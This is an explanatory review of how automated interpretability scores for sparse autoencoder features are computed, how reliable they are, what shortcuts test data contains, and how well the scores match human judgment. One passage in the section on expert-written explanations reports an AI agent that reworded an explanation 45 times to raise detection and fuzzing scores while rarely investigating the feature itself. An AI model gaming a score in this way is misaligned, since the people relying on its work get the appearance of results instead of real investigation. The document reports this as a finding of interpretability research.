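# Are automated interpretability scores valid measures of sparse autoencoder feature quality?

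## How is a feature's interpretability scored automatically?

Automated interpretability is a method for finding out what the internal parts of a language model respond to. One language model writes a short description of a part, and another tests the description by using it to predict when the part will be active. Researchers apply the method mostly to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that split a model's internal activity into thousands or millions of features. The test gives each feature a score, and researchers average these scores to argue that one SAE is better than another, or that SAEs work at all. The strength of these arguments depends on what the test measures.

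### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called its activations. A neuron is one position in this list. It is often hard to label a neuron by looking at the text that makes its activation large, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

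The suggested cause is superposition. A network benefits from representing more features than it has neurons, so it represents each feature as its own overlapping combination of neurons (a "direction"). Most features are absent from most text, so they rarely interfere with one another. If this is right, the network's meaningful units are directions rather than individual neurons, and an SAE is meant to extract them.

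The standard SAE, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write it, has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations at one token and $z$ is a much longer list with one number per feature. The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ come from training, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The encoder computes how active each feature is. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by that feature's activation and adds everything up to get $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of $x$. Training minimises the loss

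$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction. The sum of the feature activations, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises using many features at once, so nearly all of $z$ is zero on any token. Gao and colleagues' TopK variant drops this penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations.

An SAE's training loss doesn't measure whether its features are interpretable. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct its input perfectly and still have no structure worth interpreting. Someone therefore has to inspect the features, but there are far too many to inspect by hand. In Bricken and colleagues' study, one author graded 162 features and neurons against a rubric without knowing which were which. Their main SAE had 4,096 features, and the one that Gao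 and colleagues trained on GPT-4 has 16 million. At a minute each, labelling those 16 million would take one person about 130 working years.

### Explain, simulate, correlate

OpenAI had already run into this problem with ordinary neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the job to GPT-4 and ran it on all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, and Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, both describe the procedure in detail. For one neuron it goes like this:

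1. Run some 60,000 random excerpts, each 64 tokens long, through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation on every token. Pick out the five excerpts with the highest activations.
2. Set negative activations to zero, rescale the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and show GPT-4 the five excerpts as a list of tokens with a number beside each. GPT-4, as the explainer, writes a short explanation of what makes the neuron active.
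3. Give GPT-4 the explanation and some new excerpts, without the true activations. As the scorer (the original term is "simulator"), it predicts a number from 0 to 10 for every token.
4. Compute the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the truth.

With $a_t$ for the true activation on token $t$, $s_t$ for the simulated one, and bars for averages, the simulation score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

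The correlation between predicted and true activations equals 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true activations, and 0 when there is no linear relation. It doesn't depend on absolute scale, so predicting 10 when the true activation is 8 doesn't by itself lower the score.

The choice of excerpts in step 3 matters a good deal. The usual compromise is "top-and-random" scoring, which uses five excerpts that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. Using only random text would be the principled choice, but most neurons are inactive on most text, so ten random excerpts may contain no strong activation.

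Most neurons scored poorly: OpenAI counted just over 1,000 with a score of at least 0.8, about a third of one per cent. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports an average of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. Lee and colleagues note that a neuron may score low because it has no simple function or because GPT-4 failed to spot the one it has. Bills and colleagues also checked the scores against human preferences and against the effect of swapping simulated activations into the network.

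SAE researchers adopted the procedure within months. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write explanations and the cheaper GPT-3.5 to simulate activations. SAE features scored higher than neurons, random directions and older ways of decomposing activations, though the advantage had almost disappeared by the network's last layer. Scores varied widely among the first five features from one layer. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, an explanation about legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, worse than an explanation with no predictive value.

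Bricken and colleagues argued that for a sparse feature, top-and-random scoring mostly tests whether the scorer can tell large activations from zero. They therefore drew half of their test passages from across the feature's whole activation range. They used Claude as both explainer and scorer, and computed a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw values. Other papers stayed closer to the original method. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) reports Pearson correlations for 1,000 features per SAE, with Google's Gemini Flash in both roles, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same steps as Cunningham and colleagues, including the use of GPT-3.5.

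### The word "stop"

Simulation has a known weakness, and it showed up early. Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI team, found a neuron that responds to "stop" at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and noticed that GPT-4's explanations tended to be too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open-source tools for this work, uses a similar case: a feature that is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explainer misses the condition and writes "the word stop". Treating "don't" as a single token, here is an eight-token sentence with a true activation of 8 on the first "stop":

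| | We | just | don't | stop | at | the | stop | sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated from "the word stop" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The averages are 1 and 2.5. The numerator is 60 and the denominator is $\sqrt{56 \times 150} \approx 91.7$, so the score is about 0.65. That is a real penalty, but 0.65 is still far above what most neurons get. If the text ended with "at the red light" instead, the second "stop" would be gone, the simulated activations would be 10 on the fourth token and 0 elsewhere, and the same wrong explanation would score a perfect 1.

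Recall is the share of real activations that an explanation correctly predicts, and precision is the share of its predicted activations that are real. The explanation "the word stop" has full recall but poor precision. A test reveals the poor precision only if its text includes "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it, and a handful of excerpts usually doesn't. Gao and colleagues conclude that the simulation score depends disproportionately on recall, and that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

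### Explanations as yes/no classifiers

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which grew out of EleutherAI's work, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) argue that an explanation should instead separate passages that activate the feature from passages that do not. They reason that whether a feature is active matters more than how strongly, because an SAE feature is at zero almost everywhere. A predictor that only identified where the feature was active, and guessed its average nonzero activation there, would already capture most of the variation. They criticise simulation for concentrating on activating passages, which make up less than 0.01 per cent of the relevant text for a typical feature.

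Detection is the simplest test built on this idea. The scorer reads the explanation and a batch of five short passages, then labels each passage 1 if it predicts that the passage activates the feature and 0 if not. In EleutherAI's July 2024 version, each feature gets 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random non-activating passages. Because the groups differ in size, the score is balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on activating passages and its accuracy on non-activating ones. Guessing gives 0.5. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 passages of each kind and found a median score of about 0.74 for real explanations, against 0.51 for explanations assigned at random. Other papers report detection as an AUROC, the probability that the scorer ranks a random activating passage above a random non-activating one, where chance is also 0.5.

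Fuzzing, unlike detection, tests whether an explanation identifies the specific tokens that activate a feature. The scorer sees passages with certain tokens marked by delimiters and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. EleutherAI took seven activating passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range. It marked the activating tokens in five of them and randomly chosen tokens where the feature was inactive in the other two.

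The same explanation can score very differently on different tests. For one feature in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B, an explanation that began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could match a marked "is" to this explanation, but such verbs appear in all kinds of passages, so the explanation didn't help it identify the passages that activated the feature. Another explanation, about web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because simulation required the scorer to predict which parts of the address were active. Across 800 explanations, simulation had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing and 0.44 with detection.

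Paulo and colleagues also propose two scores that need no yes/no answers from the scorer. Surprisal scoring measures how much more probability a base language model assigns to a passage when it follows the explanation instead of the filler text "Various unrelated sentences". A good explanation should raise the probability of activating passages more than that of non-activating ones, and the score is the AUROC for separating the two groups by this increase. Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query and uses a small model to turn the query and the passages into vectors. The score is the AUROC for separating the same two groups by their similarity to the query. Both scores correlate weakly with simulation scores (0.15 and 0.28).

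A large part of the appeal of these methods is price. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, in US dollars:

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | 588 | 5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | 676 | 6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | 3,600 | 31,500 |
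| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | 18,700 | 219,100 |

All-at-once simulation takes its predictions for a whole passage from the probabilities that the scorer assigns to tokens in its prompt. Providers of the leading closed models do not reveal these probabilities, so anyone without a local model has to pay for token-by-token simulation. Embedding scoring costs about $50. At these rates, scoring every feature in the 16-million-feature SAE would cost roughly $94,000 by detection with Llama and $3 million by token-by-token simulation.

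Detection tests have since become common. Zhang and Wang report that SAEBench, a widely used suite of SAE benchmarks, uses GPT-4o mini for scoring. *C$^{2}$R* (2026), which proposes a new SAE training method, samples 128 features from each SAE and has GPT-5-mini predict whether each feature will activate on 15 unseen passages.

The yes/no approach could fix the "stop" problem, but only with the right negatives. A scorer given the explanation "the word stop" will accept every activating passage, since all of them contain the word. If none of the non-activating passages contains "stop", it will reject them all, and the detection score is 1.0. If they all contain "stop" in some other context, it will wrongly accept them, and the score is 0.5, the same as guessing. Random negatives rarely contain "stop", so the score stays close to 1.0. If one in 100 contains it, the score is 0.995. Fuzzing hardly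 helps, because its wrong marks land on random tokens, which are seldom another "stop". Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random passages cannot show whether a feature responds to a token in general or only in a certain context. They suggest taking negatives from the passages that activate similar features.

### What a score is supposed to show

A score is reliable if it stays the same when only arbitrary details change, such as which random passages are in the test. It is valid if it captures what people use it to measure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) treats reliability as a precondition for validity. A score that changes with the choice of passages is a poor guide to any fixed property of the feature. But a reliable score can still be invalid. The explanation "the word stop" is wrong, yet it would score close to 1.0 in nearly all of a thousand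 tests against fresh random negatives.

Validity also depends on the claim, and researchers use these scores to support three that differ a lot in strength.

The weakest claim is that the explanation predicts which text activates the feature. Simulation, detection and fuzzing test this claim, at least for text similar to the test passages. OpenAI warned from the start that a high-scoring explanation might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since it only describes a correlation.

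A high score is not enough to show that a feature is understandable and does what its explanation says. "Understandable" usually means that the feature represents a single concept, which the scores do not check. Zhang and Wang observe that a feature responding to five unrelated things can score as well as a feature for one concept, provided the explanation lists all five. The tests described here also leave out the feature's effects on the network's output. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the explanation "active on full stops" would score the same either way. Paulo and colleagues added a separate method, intervention scoring, to assess a feature's effects.

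The strongest claim is that the SAE has found something the network learned. Comparisons between SAEs tend to rely on this claim, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that low average scores can indicate a poor-quality SAE. But Bricken and colleagues point out that activations reflect both the input text and what the network does with it, so a feature might look interpretable because of either. For example, Korean text differs from English text, and some of that difference will appear in the activations whether or not the network has learned anything about Korean. A detection or simulation score cannot separate the two sources, because the scorer uses only passages of text and the feature's activations on them.

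## How much does the score depend on the way the test is set up?

A score can show that an explanation fits a feature only if the score depends mainly on the explanation and the feature. But it also depends on details that readers of a paper rarely see, such as which passages the explainer and the scorer each receive and how the software prepares them.

### Choosing the passages

An explainer can base its description of a feature only on the passages it is given. For more than 500 features, Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing these passages: taking those with the highest activations, sampling randomly from all activating passages, and sampling evenly across the activation range. They then scored every explanation on activating passages from the whole range and on non-activating ones.

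Explanations written from the top passages were concise and specific. They helped the scorer reject non-activating passages but missed many weaker activations, and their average detection and fuzzing scores were lower than those of explanations written from the whole range. For one feature, the top passages produced an explanation about a buffer that separates or protects one thing from another, which scored 0.74 on detection. With passages from the whole range, the explanation also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and the score rose to 0.93. A wider sample can also lower the score. For another feature, the top passages produced an explanation about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while the wider sample produced a vague one about words near prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

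Testing the first "buffer" explanation only on the feature's most activating passages would not have revealed what it missed. This set-up is common. In most of their experiments, van der Ben and colleagues used each feature's most activating passages both to write explanations and to test them.

Tests can also score broad explanations, such as "the word stop", too highly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) checked whether scores on 18 metrics drop when an explanation becomes far too narrow or far too broad. Recall, AUROC and top-and-random correlation each failed at least one check, while ordinary Pearson correlation passed both.

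An explanation may also fit many features equally well. In one existing set of annotations, 101 features share the explanation "plural nouns". *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes dividing a detection score by the number of features that share the explanation. This is easy to compute but crude, since it lowers an accurate explanation's score whenever other features share it. The paper's stronger proposal is to take negative examples from similar features, as Paulo and colleagues also suggested, and count how often the scorer rates the right passage higher.

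### Scoring the same features again

In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change when the features stay the same and the procedure doesn't. They used SAEs for two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features per experiment. Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. They varied four things, one at a time:

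- **Corpus:** the Pile (mixed web text), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- **Draw:** five random selections of ten passages from each feature's 100 most activating ones.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Paraphrase:** the original explanation and three rewordings of it.

Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they computed a purity score, which measures whether the feature's strongest activations fall on passages that express the concept in the explanation. Their main measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

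$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance is the spread of scores between different features. The second is the spread of a single feature's scores when the procedure changes. An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score. Near 0, a feature's score under one condition is almost no guide to its score under another. By the usual convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values from 0.75 are good. In each cell below, Pythia-160M comes first and Apertus-8B second:

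| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation makes little difference to simulation and detection. Changing the passages makes a large difference to everything: no score reaches 0.5 across corpora or draws, and simulation is at about zero across draws. (An estimate can fall slightly below zero when one feature's scores vary as much as the scores of different features.)

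For one feature of Pythia-160M, the explainer wrote nearly the same explanation in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variables. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Since the explanation hardly changed, the variation must have come from the test passages. Researchers therefore can't check reliability by confirming that repeated runs produce similar explanations.

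Repeating the test and averaging the scores would improve reliability in some cases. If the errors in separate draws are independent, the average of $k$ draws has a reliability of $k\rho/(1+(k-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the ICC for one draw. Detection on Pythia-160M would need about 14 draws to raise its reliability from 0.18 to 0.75. Simulation has an ICC of zero, so averaging would not improve its reliability.

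These problems matter most when researchers use scores to compare SAEs. For simulation on Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues attribute 59 per cent of the variance to the draw and less than 7 per cent to the SAE's architecture. Their appendix gives 50 and 2 per cent, which support the same conclusion. Architecture's largest share was 11 per cent, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounted for 50 per cent. Even there, the differences between architectures are hard to interpret. The three architectures had average detection scores between 0.62 and 0.70, but one of them averaged 0.62 in one experiment and 0.70 in another that used the same corpus, explainer and scorer with a different random sample of features.

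The average score can stay the same while the ranking of individual features changes, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. On Apertus-8B, the average detection score was 0.60 in all five draws, yet the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another no more than two random lists of ten would. This matters little if only the average is needed, but anyone who picks the ten highest-scoring features to study or to steer a model with would be picking almost at random.

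Some averages also varied across draws; the average simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. Chance alone can't explain such a gap in an average over about 240 features, so something about each draw must have shifted many features' scores together. A shared shift lowers the ICC for draws even if the features keep their order. But it can't change which features rank in the top ten, and the top-ten lists also overlapped only at chance level, so the shift doesn't fully explain the unreliability.

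Low agreement between corpora is easier to defend, because a feature that responds to one kind of text may be easier to explain in that kind of text. The explanation of one Pythia-160M feature was about bacterial species when the passages came from the Pile and about computer viruses when they came from GitHub, and both explanations earned high simulation scores. The feature may well respond to a broad idea of infection. However, van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which are similar enough that specialisation is unlikely to be the cause.

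Their results for fuzzing and simulation may understate how well those methods can work. The average fuzzing score was between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, whereas Paulo and colleagues had a median of 0.76. If nearly all features score about the same, there is little difference between them to detect, and the ICC will be low even if the method could work well in another setup. For simulation, the prompt printed in the appendix has the scorer give one number per passage, although the paper defines the score over tokens. If the experiments used that prompt, each correlation was calculated from very few numbers.

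The study also covers only one scorer and one layer of each model, and it reports testing reliability, not validity. It recommends running the test on several draws before comparing SAEs, and reporting the ICC or the overlap between the top lists.

### Scoring without reading the explanation

A more basic problem is that a scorer may be able to answer correctly without the explanation. Neuronpedia, a public website that collects explanations of SAE features, stores many fuzzing tests along with the scorer's answer to every item. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, analysed 1,001 of these tests, covering 500 random features from one SAE for GPT-2 small. The scorers, nearly always Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that ignores both the explanation and the text, and answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked,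 gets 0.979.

The rule works because of how the software builds the items. It cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token, the centre, in 91 per cent of cases. It then marks every token with at least 30 per cent of the passage's highest activation, so it nearly always marks the ninth. In non-activating passages it marks tokens at random, but it resets the random-number generator each time. The marks therefore repeatedly land in the same positions, which almost never include the centre. The number of marks also helps to distinguish the passages, averaging 3.6 in non-activating ones and 1.9 in activating ones. A rule that only counts marks gets 0.969.

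Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's current code and had to infer which version had produced the stored tests. A wrong guess would affect only the position of the marks in non-activating passages. If those marks fell at random, about one non-activating passage in five would have a marked centre, and the centre rule would score 0.880. It would then beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 tests, a majority small enough to be due to chance. The counting rule does not use positions, so it would still score 0.969.

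EleutherAI's current code no longer centres the passages by default, but it provides another cue by marking the 25th of 32 tokens in every non-activating passage and in only 4 per cent of activating ones. On items that Chen built with this code, a rule that rejects any passage with that mark scores 0.978. The code also reuses some passages, so for every feature the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test passages. SAEBench shows its passages without marks, so none of these rules applies to it.

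There is a general limit on what such rules can achieve. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the probability distributions of the marks in activating and non-activating passages. The balanced accuracy (BA) of any rule that reads only the marks satisfies

$$\mathrm{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\bigr)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 1 when the marks always reveal the answer and 0 when the distributions are identical. Software that drew both sets of marks from the same distribution would therefore hold every such rule to 0.5. Chen derived this remedy but did not build a test with it.

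In the data that OpenAI published with its 2023 method, the cue is the order of the excerpts. Each neuron's five most activating excerpts come first. On 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity on every token of those five, and none elsewhere, has an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations. GPT-4's simulations have 0.160. GPT-4 did not see the excerpts in this order, so it can't have used the cue. The comparison shows something else, which is that a good simulation score does not require finding the active tokens. Chen splits the score into two parts:

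$$r = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)} + r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B\hat B}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the excerpts' averages. $B$ is the share of the variance in true activations that lies between excerpts, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. If a predictor gives every token in an excerpt the same value, $\hat B = 1$, so the within-excerpt term vanishes and the score can be as high as $\sqrt{B}$. For these neurons $\sqrt{B}$ averages 0.288, well above GPT-4's score. Top-and-random sampling makes such a score possible because it combines strongly activating excerpts with ones where the neuron is mostly inactive.

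### Do the shortcuts change the results?

Language models may not use a shortcut even when one exists. For 50 of the Neuronpedia features, Chen looked at the items where the centre rule gives the wrong answer, which came to 16 for each of three scorers. Each scorer accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating passages with an unmarked centre and rejected all five non-activating passages with a marked centre. This suggests that the scorers did not rely on the centre mark, though 16 items are too few to be sure. It is less clear whether they used the counting cue, because they tended to do better on features where the counting rule did better, with a rank correlation of about 0.3.

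Chen also tested whether the cues change which features score highest, using simulation scores rather than fuzzing for 49 features. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that picks from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Jev scored each feature once on Neuronpedia's centred passages and once on natural web text cut at random points, where a token's position doesn't help predict whether the feature is active. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.73. The scores on centred passages had a lower correlation, 0.51, with those of a rule that always predicts activity at the centre. The test did not show that the cue distorts the ranking, by the criterion Chen had set in advance. However, the test was small and used only one scorer, and it could have missed a partial distortion.

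It also makes simulation look better than the draws of van der Ben and colleagues do. Based on the agreement between two halves of the same set of passages, the highest correlation Chen could have expected was about 0.9, so Jev's ranking of features was fairly reliable. Jev predicted a value for every token and the explanations stayed fixed, whereas each draw in the other study came with a new explanation. Simulation scores may therefore be unreliable in some set-ups and quite reliable in others, which is a reason to measure reliability each time.

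Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the centred passages to 0.331 on natural text, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. The natural passages were also longer and included a larger share of non-activating text, so the cue may not account for the whole drop.

Training a scorer on centred passages is riskier. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages to predict, with the help of explanations, which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 on new features, while the same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83 per cent as much. On natural text, the score of the version with explanations fell to 0.193.

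Natural text also provides the best evidence that scorers do use explanations. Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the explanations so that the scorer read one written for a different feature. Always predicting activity at the same position scored only 0.015, even with the best position chosen in hindsight. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. As a general standard, Chen proposes that a score counts as evidence about an explanation only if it beats every rule that ignores the explanation and loses that advantage when the explanations are shuffled. Jev meets this standard on natural text. It scores higher on the centred passages but fails the standard there, because it doesn't beat the score of about 0.72 from always predicting activity at the centre.

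## Do high scores agree with human judgment, causal effects and usefulness?

Even a reliable test without shortcuts shows only that an explanation predicts where a feature is active. To find out whether people can understand the feature and whether it does what the explanation says, researchers have compared the scores with human judgments, the effects of changing features inside the network, and how well the features work as tools.

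### Human ratings

According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues checked whether people also preferred the explanations with higher scores, because GPT-4 might have been writing explanations that only GPT-4 could use. They found that people did prefer them. This shows that the scores rank explanations sensibly, though people can prefer one explanation to another even when both are poor.

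Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well an explanation fitted a passage. The lowest rating meant the explanation had nothing to do with the text, and the highest meant it described the activation of the tokens. The ratings covered 81 explanations and 700 passages, with at least five passages per feature. The average ratings correlated most strongly with fuzzing scores (Spearman correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60), detection (0.59), surprisal (0.34) and embedding scores (0.32).

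With only 81 explanations, fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could be due to chance, and fuzzing was one of the least stable scores when van der Ben and colleagues repeated the tests. Like the scores, the ratings can fail to penalize explanations that are too broad, such as "the word stop". The rating scale makes sense only for passages that activate the feature, so raters have no reason to mark such explanations down. *Beyond Top Activations*, which proposes a cheaper way to collect such ratings, notes that crowdsourced evaluations are noisy and typically cover only the inputs with the highest activations.

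A stricter check is to have people do the scorer's task. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of SAE features in medical search, five medical experts read the explanations of 30 features and judged whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Half of the 30 passages were activating. The experts' average answers correlated at 0.81 with the correct answers and were right for 27 passages. So people can use at least some high-scoring explanations to predict when a feature is active. But all 30 features came from the 60 with the highest scores, so the study can't show whether people do worse with low-scoring explanations.

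### Finding the intruder

All these comparisons evaluate an explanation of a feature, and the explanation can be poor even when the feature is clear. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) instead counts a feature as interpretable if someone who has seen examples of it can tell which other passages activate it, even if they can't put the pattern into words.

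In their test, an evaluator sees five short passages and has to pick out the intruder, the one that does not activate the feature. The intruder activates other features, while the remaining four passages activate this one to a similar degree. Markers highlight the active tokens in those four and randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

The two researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from four SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the intruder 65 per cent of the time on average, and 78 per cent of the time when the passages came from the top tenth of the activation range. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the features and below 30 per cent on one in seven. Across features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the same test had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with theirs. They mostly did better than Claude,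 which suggests that the model wasn't relying on patterns too obscure for people to see.

This is closer agreement than any explanation-based score achieved, partly because people and model did the same task. It shows that a model can stand in for a person on the intruder test, but not that detection or fuzzing scores would rank these features the same way. The human raters also designed the test, and they saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages for most features. On a smaller set of 40 features, two human raters' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69. Because the intruder's marks fall at random, the test might also contain cues like those Chen found in fuzzing.

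One clear advantage of the intruder test is that a feature responding to several unrelated things can't score well just because its explanation lists them all. Four passages about unrelated things would have nothing obvious in common, so the intruder would be hard to spot.

Paulo and Belrose also ran a version in which all five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different part of its activation range. If a feature only signalled that one concept was present, strong and weak activations would look alike and accuracy would stay near chance, which is 20 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B identified the odd passage 51 per cent of the time when four passages came from the top tenth of the range and one from the bottom tenth. Weak activations therefore often occur in recognisably different text, which may be why explanations written from the top passages tend to miss them.

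### When experts write the explanations

If a score measures the quality of explanations, careful human experts should do well on it. Parkhamchuk and Payne tried this in a project they described on LessWrong, an online forum. They used an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and compared three sources of explanations: Delphi, which is EleutherAI's software for explaining and scoring features; an AI agent that could run its own experiments on a feature; and interpretability researchers, who could test their own prompts and amplify the feature to see what happened. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the scorer. The average scores for 27 features, in per cent, were:

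| Source of explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| AI agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

The experts had the best explanation for only one of the 27 features. In one comparison, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5 per cent on detection. The expert's explanation, which scored 59 per cent, was that the feature is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date".

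Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the scorer penalises careful explanations. The experts tried to cover weak activations and edge cases, and the resulting qualifications may have made their explanations hard for a model to apply as a rule. The "so far" case supports this. Every passage that fits Delphi's explanation also fits the expert's, so a competent reader of the expert's longer version should recognise at least as many activating passages. The longer version could lose points only on non-activating passages that contain "thus far" or "to date", and random text rarely contains either. The embedding scores also support it. They measure only how similar an explanation is to each passage, without any reasoning about the explanation, and the experts' explanations came within two points of Delphi's.

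The other possibility is that the experts' explanations predict activations less well. For another feature, the expert wrote that it anticipates a next token related to applications. This explanation scored 55 per cent, while Delphi's description of the input text scored 85.5 per cent. The expert may have been right about what the feature does, but a statement about the next token doesn't predict well which passages activate it. Parkhamchuk and Payne also judged the expert explanations better by criteria they had set themselves, and the experts wrote with those criteria in mind.

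Human authorship alone doesn't explain the gap. When Paulo and colleagues scored human-written explanations of 100 features, the medians for detection and fuzzing were within 0.01 of those for Llama 70B's explanations, and the median for simulation was higher (0.36 against 0.29). In 2023, OpenAI found that people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4. The experts probably scored low more because of what they tried to include. Having people take the detection test with both sets of explanations would help to check this. If they did better with the experts' versions, the problem would lie with the scorer.

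The project's AI agent, which was optimising for detection and fuzzing scores, rarely used its tools for checking a feature's effect on the output, because the findings didn't raise those scores. In one run it reworded an explanation 45 times for a gain of 2 per cent, without investigating the feature any further.

### From activations to effects

Bills and colleagues made a partial check on effects inside the network with ablation scoring. They replaced a neuron's true activations with the simulated ones, let the network continue, and measured how far its predictions for the next token moved. In the notation of Atkinson and Feucht, the score is

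$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n{=}\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

$m(x)$ is the network's normal output on text $x$. The numerator measures how much the output changes when the simulated activations $s(x)$ replace those of neuron $n$, and the denominator measures how much it changes when the neuron is fixed at its average activation $\mu$. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over tokens. A score of 1 means the simulation leaves the network's output unchanged, and 0 means it is no better than the constant average.

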